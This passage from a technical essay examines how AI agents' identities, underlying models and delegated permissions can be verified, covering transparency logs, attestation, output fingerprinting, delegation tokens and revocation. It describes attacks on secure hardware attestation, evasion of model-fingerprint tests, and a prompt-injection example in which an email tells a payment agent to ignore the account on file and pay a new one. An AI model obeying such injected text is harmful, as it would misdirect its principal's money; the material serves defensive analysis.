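The browser in step 3 relies on the log's promise to add the entry, which may not be in the tree yet. The browser could request proof from the log later, but the request would reveal to the log's operator which website the user had visited. Monitors and other auditors can check that logs add entries by the deadline. If an entry is missing after that, the signed timestamp is evidence that the log broke its promise. A false certificate can be used for up to twice the merge delay before anyone can find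 it, or two days if the delay is 24 hours.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose a log has eight entries, *d*₀ to *d*₇, and the supplier's certificate is *d*₅. The log hashes each entry to get *a*₀ to *a*₇. It hashes these in pairs to get *b*₀ to *b*₃, and hashes those in pairs to get *c*₀ and *c*₁. The hash of *c*₀ and *c*₁ is the top hash, *R*.

To prove that *d*₅ is in the tree, the log supplies three hashes: *a*₄, *b*₃ and *c*₀. The checker already has the certificate and computes

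*a*₅ = *H*(*d*₅)

*b*₂ = *H*(*a*₄, *a*₅)

*c*₁ = *H*(*b*₂, *b*₃)

*R* = *H*(*c*₀, *c*₁)

If the result equals the top hash in the signed tree head, the certificate is in the log. The checker never needs to see the other seven entries. To fake a proof for a missing certificate, the log would have to find different inputs that produce the same hash, which the hash function is supposed to make infeasible. The real calculation also puts one marker in front of entries and another in front of pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

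Each supplied hash takes the checker up one level, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. For *n* entries, the proof therefore needs at most

⌈log₂ *n*⌉

hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. A billion entries need 30, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. With SHA-256, a common hash function whose output is 32 bytes long, the whole proof takes 960 bytes.

### Proving that the log has only grown

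A dishonest log operator might delete or alter an embarrassing entry. A monitor can rule this out by asking for a consistency proof between an old tree head and a new one.

Suppose the monitor saved the tree head when the log had six entries. The top hash was then *H*(*c*₀, *b*₂), because *c*₀ covers the first four entries and *b*₂ covers the next two. The log now has eight entries and supplies *c*₀, *b*₂ and *b*₃. The monitor checks that

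*H*(*c*₀, *b*₂) = old top hash

*H*(*c*₀, *H*(*b*₂, *b*₃)) = new top hash

If the log had altered *d*₂ in the meantime, *c*₀ would have changed, and no single value of *c*₀ would satisfy both equations. The proof needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, or 31 for a billion entries. It covers only the monitor's two tree heads, so a dishonest log could still show someone else a different history.

A false certificate passes both of these checks as easily as a genuine one, so a certificate's presence in the log does not show that it is genuine. Laurie and colleagues write that logs do not detect wrongly issued certificates themselves and rely on interested parties, such as domain owners, to look for them.

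### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, a Thawte-branded CA run by Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in the logs. It was for an Extended Validation certificate, for which the CA also checks the organisation. Chrome had required CAs to log these certificates since January. The precertificate came from an internal test and was valid for only a day.

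Symantec then reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident* (Wilson, 2015) noted that this figure followed a supposedly "exhaustive review". But Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs, according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec searched again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 certificates for domains that nobody had ever registered.

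The logs let outsiders show that Symantec's own review was incomplete. They would have been more useful if they had covered more certificates, so Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. Google said its products might otherwise show users a warning. Its control of Chrome made the evidence from the logs hard for Symantec to ignore.

The 2,458 certificates also show a limit of relying on domain owners to find false certificates. An unregistered domain has no owner to notice one, so somebody has to examine all the certificates a CA issues.

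### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up domain names for millions of devices. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for this address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake during internal tests.

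Fina submitted the certificates to public logs, but the first public report that Cloudflare lists came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Cloudflare's staff mishandled two private reports over the next two days and began investigating only after a report on a public mailing list. They identified nine of the certificates within 15 minutes of declaring an incident. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve, but Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, pointed out on 3 September that the other three were still valid. Fina revoked those the next morning.

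Cloudflare operates logs itself and offers customers a monitor that warns them about false certificates. It gave three reasons for missing these:

- Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses.
- It had so many certificates of its own that staff could not review every alert, and it had not built good enough filters.
- Because of all the unnecessary alerts, it had not turned on alerting for all its domains.

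Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate its service, but it could not be certain. An attacker would have needed a matching private key, a way to intercept traffic and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, while Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not.

Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs, but most of the software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 requires none. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and that software would have accepted them anyway.

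Google reported the false precertificate within four days, whereas the certificates for 1.1.1.1 went unreported for a year and a half. Both were in public logs, but only Google was watching the logs effectively. A small supplier is unlikely to do better than Cloudflare unless it pays someone to watch them for it.

### What an ANS log records

The Agent Name Service (ANS) applies the same method to agents. In the example that Courtney and colleagues give, a log entry has these fields, filled in here for the supplier's invoicing agent:

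| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | Registration |
| Agent | invoices.supplier.example, version 1.0.0, with a display name |
| Operator | The registrar's number for whoever controls the domain, and optionally an LEI |
| Certificates | Fingerprints of the server certificate and the identity certificate |
| DNS records | The text of the records that lead clients to the agent and its log entry |
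| Checks | How the registrar confirmed control of the domain, and whether the domain uses DNSSEC |
| Dates | When the registration was issued and when it expires |
| Registrar | Which part of the registrar's system handled the application |

The registrar signs the entry. If the supplier submitted a description of the agent, the registrar also records a hash of it, so others can tell if the published description later changes. Renewals and revocations get their own entries, and each new version links to the one it replaces. The entry has no field for the model the agent runs on or for what its principal allows it to do.

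An ANS client can check proof that an entry is in the log, instead of relying on a promise as a browser does. The registrar adds the entry to the log before it gives the supplier its certificates, and the log returns an inclusion proof along with the entry. The supplier can also attach the proof to the agent's published description. The payment agent can then check it without contacting the log, so the log's operator doesn't learn that the two companies are about to do business.

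### What the supplier's monitor would catch

In the $50,000 case, the supplier could run a monitor that checks every new entry in the ANS log against the supplier's own DNS records.

| What happens | What the monitor finds |
|---|---|
| An attacker tricks the registrar into registering a false agent at the supplier's domain | An entry with certificate fingerprints the supplier doesn't recognise |
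| An attacker changes the supplier's DNS record to point to a malicious website | A DNS record that no longer matches the log |
| An attacker registers an agent at a look-alike domain | An entry under another name, which a search for the supplier's own domain misses |
| An attacker uses a look-alike domain without registering with ANS | Nothing in the ANS log |
| The supplier replaces the model but keeps the version number | Nothing |
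| The real agent asks for payment to a new account without permission | Nothing |

The supplier could catch more look-alikes by searching for names similar to its own, though this would raise some false alarms. It could also search for its own LEI in entries under domains it doesn't control, which would expose an impostor that had copied the LEI. An attacker who stays out of ANS still needs an ordinary web certificate, so the supplier should also watch the Certificate Transparency logs.

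A monitor can also detect a problem too late. Courtney and colleagues want the registrar's own monitors to notice a changed DNS record within 24 hours, but the payment agent might send $50,000 within seconds. The payment agent could wait a few days before paying an agent whose certificate is new to the log, giving the supplier time to object. But ANS requires a new identity certificate for every software change, so an agent whose software changes every week would often look new. The payment agent could apply the delay only to first payments and large sums.

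Under the same rule, a supplier with 1,000 agents that each change once a week would create 52,000 log entries a year. A person reading them would soon be overwhelmed by alerts, as Cloudflare was. But the supplier's own systems start each registration, so software could compare new entries with the supplier's release records and send an alert only when they don't match.

Courtney and colleagues forbid a registrar to act on a single outside monitor's report of a false entry, because a competitor could send false reports to get an agent removed. Several monitors must agree and supply evidence, which the registrar checks itself. If the registrar confirms the problem, it adds a suppression notice to the log, and directories that follow the log stop listing the agent. The registrar can later reverse a suppression, but not a revocation.

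The biggest weakness is that clients don't have to check the log. Of the three levels of checking in ANS, only Gold includes a log check. A breached registrar could obtain a false identity certificate from its private CA without creating a log entry, so the supplier's monitor wouldn't detect it. Clients that checked only the certificate would accept it, much as the software that connects to 1.1.1.1 accepts unlogged certificates. Logging works much better on the web because major browsers enforce it, and nothing comparable enforces it for agents.

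### SCITT, the IETF's general design

Certificate Transparency covers only web certificates, but an agent may depend on other signed claims, such as an auditor's report. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a general design for logging such claims, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe it for software claims in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* and say it could work for other products too.

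Suppose an auditor has examined version 1.0.0 of the invoicing agent.

1. The auditor signs a statement that names the auditor as issuer and the agent as subject.
2. The auditor sends the statement to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is there.
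4. The supplier attaches the receipt to the statement and gives both to the payment agent.
5. The payment agent checks the auditor's signature and the receipt, for which it needs the public keys of the auditor and the service but no connection to the log.

The service must also log its registration policy, so outsiders can see which rules applied when it accepted a statement. The auditor can register the same statement with several services and collect a receipt from each. If the auditor later finds a fault, it can register a new statement about the same agent. But the old receipt still verifies, so the payment agent has to look for newer statements before relying on that receipt.

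Like a certificate log, the service does not vouch for what it records. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement proves only that its issuer made it. They advise relying parties to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. An issuer can still register favourable statements and leave out the rest, and that check can't reveal an unfavourable audit that nobody registered.

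SCITT is further along in the standards process than the proposals for naming agents. The IETF published the SCITT architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, which means the IETF reviewed and approved it, unlike an individual's draft. In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed that a companion document, on how software should communicate with a transparency service, was with the editors who prepare standards for publication. The page also listed 39 related documents, 15 with "agent" in the title. Most of those 15 propose ways to record what agents do rather than who vouches for them, and its author has abandoned one of them.

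Courtney and colleagues require an ANS log to work as a SCITT transparency service, but they list formal compliance as future work. If ANS logs adopted the standard receipt format, a payment agent could use the same software to check both a registration and an audit.

### What public entries reveal about a business

Competitors can also read the supplier's genuine entries in a log that the supplier checks for false ones. Laurie and colleagues warn that certificate logs can reveal domain names otherwise hard to discover, and that a name may show which software a service runs. An attacker can use that information to choose a target.

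ANS entries reveal more because they include version numbers, dates and a display name. A competitor could learn how many agents the supplier has registered publicly, roughly what each one does and how often it changes. A name like merger-review.supplier.example could reveal a deal before the company announced it. An attacker who knew of a flaw in version 1.0.0 could look for agents with no newer version registered. Nobody can delete an entry, so a company can't withdraw a revealing name it published by mistake.

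The supplier can give its agents uninformative names, but customers would then find it harder to tell the agents apart. SCITT also allows an issuer to log only a hash of a sensitive document. This works well for an audit report, because the auditor can show the full text to selected customers, who can check it against the hash. It works less well for agents' names. If the log contained only a hash of each complete entry, the supplier's monitor could not find an impostor's entry by searching for the supplier's domain. Hashing the name separately would let the monitor search for names, but it would also let competitors hash likely names and look for matches.

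A company can also keep the whole log private. Courtney and colleagues describe internal versions of ANS for one organisation and shared versions for a group of partners, with the log visible only to participants. The supplier and its regular customers could use a shared version to hide their agents from competitors. But they would lose outside monitors, such as the people who noticed the certificates for 1.1.1.1 that Cloudflare's own monitoring missed.

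## Whether an outsider can check the model and the permissions

An ANS log entry could easily include fields for an agent's model and permissions, but it is unclear whether any vouching body could check what the operator enters in them. If none can, vouching bodies should confirm only operators' names, because a signature makes an unchecked claim look more reliable than it is.

A relying party could consider four kinds of evidence about the model: the operator's word, a statement signed by the company that runs the model, a report from secure hardware, and tests that identify a model from its outputs.

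### The operator's word

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a signed token in which a login service describes an agent. The fields for the model and its version hold plain text, such as "gpt-4". The signature proves that the login service issued the token with that text. Nobody has measured the model to confirm the text, so the relying party has to trust whoever supplied it.

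The supplier in the $50,000 case could swap the model without changing the version number. If it rents the model from a provider, it could also name the wrong model without knowing it. Bruckner (2026) points out in *One Token Is Enough* that sending a provider a model's name and getting text back doesn't prove that the named model wrote the text. Some names, such as those ending in "-latest", don't refer to one fixed model.

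*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where they get them. Of 24 services from three popular resellers, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. An operator that bought from them could unknowingly declare the wrong model. Other kinds of provider can have the same problem. Bruckner cites an earlier test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not match the developer's version.

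Asking an agent which model it runs on doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could name their family and developer, but answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. The researchers could also mislead the models with a standing instruction that said they were Meta's Llama.

The operator could declare a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A hash identifies the model more exactly than a name does, because changing any weight changes the hash. But someone would still have to verify which weights the machine had loaded.

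### The provider's signature

A provider knows which model it ran, so it could sign a receipt containing the model's name and hashes of the request and the response. This would expose an operator or reseller that had used a different model from the one it claimed, if the relying party could match the receipt to the answer. That may be difficult with an agent, because the operator's software can combine several responses and rewrite them before sending an answer.

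The relying party must also trust the provider, which *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls "the party whose cheating we want to detect". A provider can save money by using a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely (quantisation), skipping part of the calculation or reusing an old answer. A false receipt would at least be signed evidence against the provider if the cheating were discovered.

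Song would replace the receipt with a mathematical proof. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights, hidden instructions and other settings without revealing them. For each response, it then proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the commitment. If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, the chance of catching this with *k* samples is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

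With σ = 0.5 and *k* = 105, a false proof has a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of passing. A provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would still succeed with probability at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion.

At this default setting, the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that skips slightly less than half of the calculation. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 691 samples instead of 105, which is about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the default is enough to catch the usual ways of cheating, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes the whole calculation wrong.

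Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Producing one took 450 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU) for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. That delay might be acceptable for occasional audits or disputes, but not for every message an agent sends. The model's developer would also have to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model the provider advertises.

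### Remote attestation

The configuration check that caught every swapped model in Nguyen and Husain's simulation relies on an accurate report from the agent's computer. Remote attestation is meant to secure that report by having the chip produce it. The operator runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates it from the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the process.

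1. The hardware measures the software when it starts, by computing a hash of what it loads.
2. It signs a report of this measurement with a key that leads back to the manufacturer's root.
3. The relying party checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the one it expects for the approved software.

Large models run on GPUs, so the relying party needs both an Nvidia report on the GPU and a report on the virtual machine, such as one from Intel. According to *C8s* (2026), the main processor is the trust anchor, so an attack on it can undermine the evidence about the GPU too. The measured software must also check the weights against a known hash before loading them, because otherwise the report covers only the program that runs the model.

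Speed is no longer a serious objection. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that encrypting traffic between the two processors slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero.

The relying party has to trust the chip makers and whoever calculated the expected measurement. Song adds that this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Because the hardware measures software at launch, the attestation report doesn't cover what the agent reads afterwards.

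### Attacks on secure hardware

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. By watching the memory while the chip signed a report, the researchers could work out the random number *k* in the signature. In the ECDSA scheme described earlier, anyone who knows *k* can rearrange the signing equation to get the private key:

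*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *H(m)*) mod *n*

With this key, they could sign any report they liked. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer, while their own workload ran without protection. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update.

A cheaper attack followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe a $159 device they built that blocks chosen writes to memory. An attacker who installs it can start a virtual machine with a backdoor and replace its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. Intel's software then signs the false measurement. The attacker needs physical access only once, to install the device.

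Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack on SEV-SNP, which redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. This keeps important protections switched off and lets the attacker forge valid attestation reports.

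A relying party can also receive a genuine attestation report and still be wrong about which machine it is talking to. In research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, a client verified a legitimate server but sent its data to a malicious one. None of the seven tested ways of tying the report to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

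Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like Chuang and colleagues' out of scope, and expect customers to trust whoever runs the data centre. That makes sense when a company is protecting its own data on a rented machine. But when a supplier attests its own agent on its own server, the party whose claim is in doubt has physical access to the machine. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the supplier rents the server from a cloud company, because it would need that company's help to cheat.

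*TEE Anchor* (2026) builds on this by having an organisation endorse each machine as its own. A relying party then has reason to trust the hardware report if it trusts the organisation to keep attackers away from its servers, so the evidence again depends partly on a vouching body.

### Recognising a model by its outputs

An outsider can test some models without help from the operator or the chip maker. Bruckner's method relies on models being bad at choosing randomly. Each model favours certain answers when asked many times for a random number between 1 and 100. Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, at a cost of 21 cents per model.

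To test a service, the auditor compares its answers with those from a copy of the model that the auditor trusts, such as the developer's own service. If *P* and *Q* are the two distributions of answers to a question, the distance between them is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

*D* = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))/2

where *H* here means entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. *D* is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If the trusted copy calls heads on 90% of coin flips and the service on 50%, *D* is about 0.15. The auditor averages *D* over all the questions and rejects the service if the result exceeds a threshold.

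At the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. A shorter version with about 120 queries had an error rate of 10.6%.

Those error rates are too high to justify refusing flagged agents automatically. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents misstate their model. A test with a 7.3% error rate would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 of the 950 honest ones. Most of the flagged agents would be honest, so a flag would justify little more than asking for better evidence.

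Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address a harder case, in which the provider uses a cheaper model for only some requests. They run the claimed model themselves and calculate how surprising it finds each response:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise of the *t*-th token (a word or part of one), *H*ₜ is the surprise expected under the model at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. The auditor adjusts for differences in how providers configure a model, then counts the responses with *z* above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

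With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When one request in ten went to another model, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect, with a chance of detection ranging from zero to 69% depending on who hosted it and how long the responses were.

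Quantisation can be even harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantised copies, and the classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

These tests work less well on agents than on the models behind them. Mei and colleagues tested a service that openly added its own standing instructions, which almost every agent has. Their test flagged the service in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with longer ones. An invoicing agent may also refuse to name random numbers for a test, or its operator may recognise the test questions and send them to the genuine model. Bruckner tries to avoid this by using everyday questions that an auditor can rephrase endlessly, but Mei and colleagues cite research showing that providers can spoof fingerprints.

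An auditor would do better to test the provider's service directly, but then the supplier would have to show that its agent uses that service. Mei and colleagues' method also requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

### Why the principal should sign for permissions

When the customer's finance manager allows the payment agent to pay the supplier, that decision creates the permission, so nobody has to discover it the way they have to discover which model is running. The manager's signature is the most direct evidence of the permission, and a registrar could only repeat it. The bank still has to know that the manager is authorized to commit the company. A credential for the manager's role, such as one from GLEIF's system, could show this.

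Few people have their own signing keys, so a login service usually signs for them after they log in and agree. Millions of websites and apps already work this way through OAuth and OpenID Connect. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending both protocols to agents. OpenID Connect already issues a token with information about a human user, and the proposal adds tokens that let the user delegate authority to an agent. Users could also set a policy in one place for all their agents.

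### From a user to an agent to a sub-agent

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. Nagabhushanaradhya's proposal includes a format for recording each step. Suppose the payment agent gives the transfer itself to a specialised transfer agent. The chain could look like this:

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The company's login service | The company's login service |
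| From | Finance manager | Payment agent |
| To | Payment agent | Transfer agent |
| Permissions | Read invoices, pay the supplier | Pay the supplier |
| Limits | Up to $50,000, before Friday | One invoice, within the hour |

Before releasing the money, the bank checks that

- the steps are in order of time
- it trusts the issuer of each step
- whoever received authority in one step is the one who passed it on in the next
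- no step grants a permission that the previous holder lacked
- the transfer respects all the limits
- the signatures verify, if the steps have their own signatures
- the chain satisfies the bank's own rules, such as a maximum length.

If *P*₀ is the set of the finance manager's permissions, *P*₁ the payment agent's and *P*₂ the transfer agent's, the fourth check requires

*P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀

If someone alters the second step to add permission to change the supplier's bank details, the bank rejects the chain because the payment agent never had that permission.

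Separate signatures on each step are optional in this format. Without them, the bank has to trust the login service that issued the final token about every earlier step. That may be fine inside one company, but it is a weakness when a task passes through several companies.

Narrowing the permissions at each step also doesn't limit the total paid. The payment agent could create two transfer agents and let each pay up to $50,000. Both chains would pass the subset check, so somebody has to add up the payments. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, warn more generally that a series of individually authorised steps can lead to a result that nobody approved.

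### KYA-OS, AP2 and what is in use

In KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), a delegation is a signed credential that states what it covers. The identity company Vouched donated the design to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. KYA-OS uses the decentralised identifiers described earlier, so organisations can check one another's credentials without arranging this beforehand. They would still have to decide whether the person behind an unfamiliar identifier had any authority to delegate.

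KYA-OS has three levels. The first works with existing login tokens. Agents carry delegation credentials, which the issuer can revoke, only at the second and third levels. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) mentions early demonstrations in which agents made purchases for consumers, while a task force was still refining the specification and building prototypes.

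Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, covers purchases. A customer who is present signs a "cart mandate" for particular goods at a particular price, and one who will be away signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price. A cart mandate gives the merchant the customer's signed approval, not just the agent's statement as in Visa's protocol. An intent mandate is weaker evidence of approval, because the agent still chooses which product fits the conditions.

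OAuth and OpenID Connect are deployed almost everywhere, but Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that OAuth works well only for a single step of delegation. They found no deployed standard for verifying longer chains. South and colleagues' framework is a research proposal, and OpenID Connect for Agents is one author's work, not an OpenID Foundation standard. Google announced AP2 with more than 60 partners, but that doesn't show how many purchases use AP2's mandates.

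### Which vouching model can carry which evidence

Any of the vouching models can relay the operator's claims. The other kinds of evidence depend on someone with particular knowledge, so they suit some vouching models better than others.

| Evidence | Who can produce it | Vouching models that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's receipt or proof | The company running the model | A federation in which the provider vouches for its own models |
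| Hardware report | The chip, with its maker's root | A central root for the chip, plus a federation in which cloud companies vouch for their machines |
| Output test | An auditor | A public log of audit results, or a central authority that runs the tests |
| Delegation token | The principal or its login service | A federation, or a card network for card payments |

Registrars are missing from the table because checking who controls a domain reveals nothing about the agent's model or permissions. A registrar could require an audit or a hardware report before registering an agent, but it would be passing on someone else's evidence. Peers in a web of trust can report whether an agent has behaved well, which may matter more to a customer than the model's name, but they have no special access to the model either.

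A vouching body can therefore support claims about more than the operator's name, especially claims about permissions. Evidence about the model can catch careless operators and many dishonest ones, but a determined operator with its own hardware can still defeat it.

### Valid credentials and hostile text

None of these checks covers the text an agent reads, so prompt injection is possible even when they all succeed. For example, an attacker's email could contain a note telling the reader to ignore the account on file and pay a new one, and the invoicing agent could copy that note into the invoice.

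Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that any document, email, database or web page an agent reads can carry such an instruction, and that fixed access rules cannot detect it. If the payment agent obeys the note, the bank receives a properly signed request from an agent with a valid token.

A narrow token can limit the damage. If the finance manager's token includes the supplier's account number, the bank will reject a transfer to any other account. If it specifies only the supplier and a maximum of $50,000, the bank may have no reason to reject that transfer. Even the account number wouldn't help if the note persuaded the agent to pay the supplier for goods that never arrived, because the token allows that payment.

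## How fast a bad or outdated credential can be withdrawn

A narrow delegation token limits what a misled payment agent can do, but once the company notices the problem, it also has to stop the agent. It does this by revoking the agent's credentials, which means withdrawing them before they expire. Relying parties then have to find out that the credentials have been revoked.

In the $50,000 case, any of these changes would leave behind a credential that still verifies:

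- A thief copies the invoicing agent's private key. The original still works, so the supplier may not notice for months.
- The supplier sells its domain. The old certificate still names the domain, and the supplier still has the key.
- The supplier replaces the model. Usually only the supplier knows.
- The finance manager withdraws the payment agent's permission. The manager knows immediately, but the bank does not.

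Changing hosting companies can have the same effect as selling a domain. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) points out that platforms that manage certificates for their customers create and store the private keys themselves. They may still hold valid credentials after a customer leaves.

### Revocation lists and live queries

A CA can publish a revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of the certificates it has withdrawn. Relying parties download the list regularly and reject any certificate on it. If the CA's server is down, they can use their last copy, but they miss newer revocations.

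In a live query, the relying party asks the CA about a single certificate, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), and receives a signed answer. If no answer comes, the relying party can refuse the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail).

Browsers chose soft-fail for reasons that Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, gives in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Status servers sometimes fail, and hotel Wi-Fi may block them until the guest logs in. Under hard-fail, an attacker could also disable many websites at once by overloading one status server.

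But Langley considers soft-fail useless in a browser. An attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic to exploit a stolen website key, and can then block the status query too. An attacker who can't block it can attach the CA's last favourable answer, which typically stays valid for days.

Kirk Hall disagreed in *Certificate lifetimes*, a 2017 mailing-list thread, arguing that users would be much safer if even 90% of revocation queries got an answer. Another participant quoted Langley's comparison of soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

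Langley's argument is convincing for browsers but weaker for agents. A thief with the invoicing agent's key can send false invoices from anywhere without intercepting the payment agent's traffic, so the thief usually isn't in a position to block its status queries. Langley makes a similar exception for signed programs that arrive by email. A payment agent can also hard-fail on large sums, because a supplier can wait an hour for $50,000 more easily than a person can wait for a web page.

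ANS clients also soft-fail when they can't reach the log. A client that relies on the inclusion proof attached to an agent's description can likewise miss a withdrawal, because the proof shows only that a registrar once registered the agent. The client must read the latest log entry to learn whether the registration is still active.

### Why the web is giving up live queries

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each query showed the CA which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. The service was also expensive to run, with about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. A live query about an agent's credential could reveal to the status service that two companies were about to do business.

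An option called Must-Staple avoided this leak by making the website send a recent status answer with its certificate. Browsers could then refuse a certificate that came without one. But according to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, very few subscribers requested the option, and the certificate authority planned to reject such requests from May 2025.

Firefox now uses a compressed list instead. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that the CAs' roughly 3,000 revocation lists take up 300 MB, while the compressed version requires downloading an average of 300 kB a day. The compressed list uses two filters. The first flags every revoked certificate and, by mistake, some valid ones. Public logs show which certificates exist, so Mozilla can find these mistakes in advance, and the second filter corrects them.

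Firefox updates its list of revoked certificates every 12 hours and checks it without contacting a server. If the update server is down, Firefox can still use its last copy. When Mozilla compared the two browsers' lists, Chrome's covered only about 1% of the four million revocations. A similar list for agents would need a complete record of issued credentials, which a transparency log could provide.

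### Alerts that arrive but have no effect

An update every 12 hours is slow for an agent that makes a payment every minute. An issuer can instead send an alert as soon as it revokes a credential. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines such alerts, and the foundation expects them to spread revocations in near real time (*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, 2025). Okta, which sells login software, says in *Are you AI-ready?* that organisations have no standard way to receive one another's revocations. Shared Signals offers one, but it helps only if a company's partners adopt it and act on the alerts.

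If a revocation alert gets lost, the relying party continues to accept the credential. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight gateways that controlled agents' access to files and databases. Two receivers each passed alerts to four gateways, and the researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its four. When an identity server then revoked a permission, both receivers confirmed and stored the alert. Of 225 test requests, 112 went to the disconnected gateways, and all 112 got through. With the connection working, none did.

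The result shows that a confirmed alert may have had no effect. It doesn't show how often alerts fail in practice, because the 112 requests were those assigned to the blocked gateways. Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it refuses the credential and no forbidden action has followed within a set period. Gateways could also refuse all requests when they lose contact with their receiver, but an outage would then stop honest agents too.

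*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes sending the revocation alert to the device that holds the agent's keys. The device stores the keys in secure hardware and destroys them when the company's login service revokes access. The agent can then no longer sign anything, so relying parties don't need to be notified. But if the alert never reaches the device, the keys remain usable.

### Certificates with shorter lives

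In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the lifetimes of web certificates. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour and five abstained, and all four browser makers that voted were in favour. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate records facts as they stood on the day it was issued, so it becomes less reliable with age. It also says that the services for checking whether a certificate has been revoked are unreliable, whereas relying parties enforce expiry dates very reliably.

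| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Oldest domain check a CA may reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

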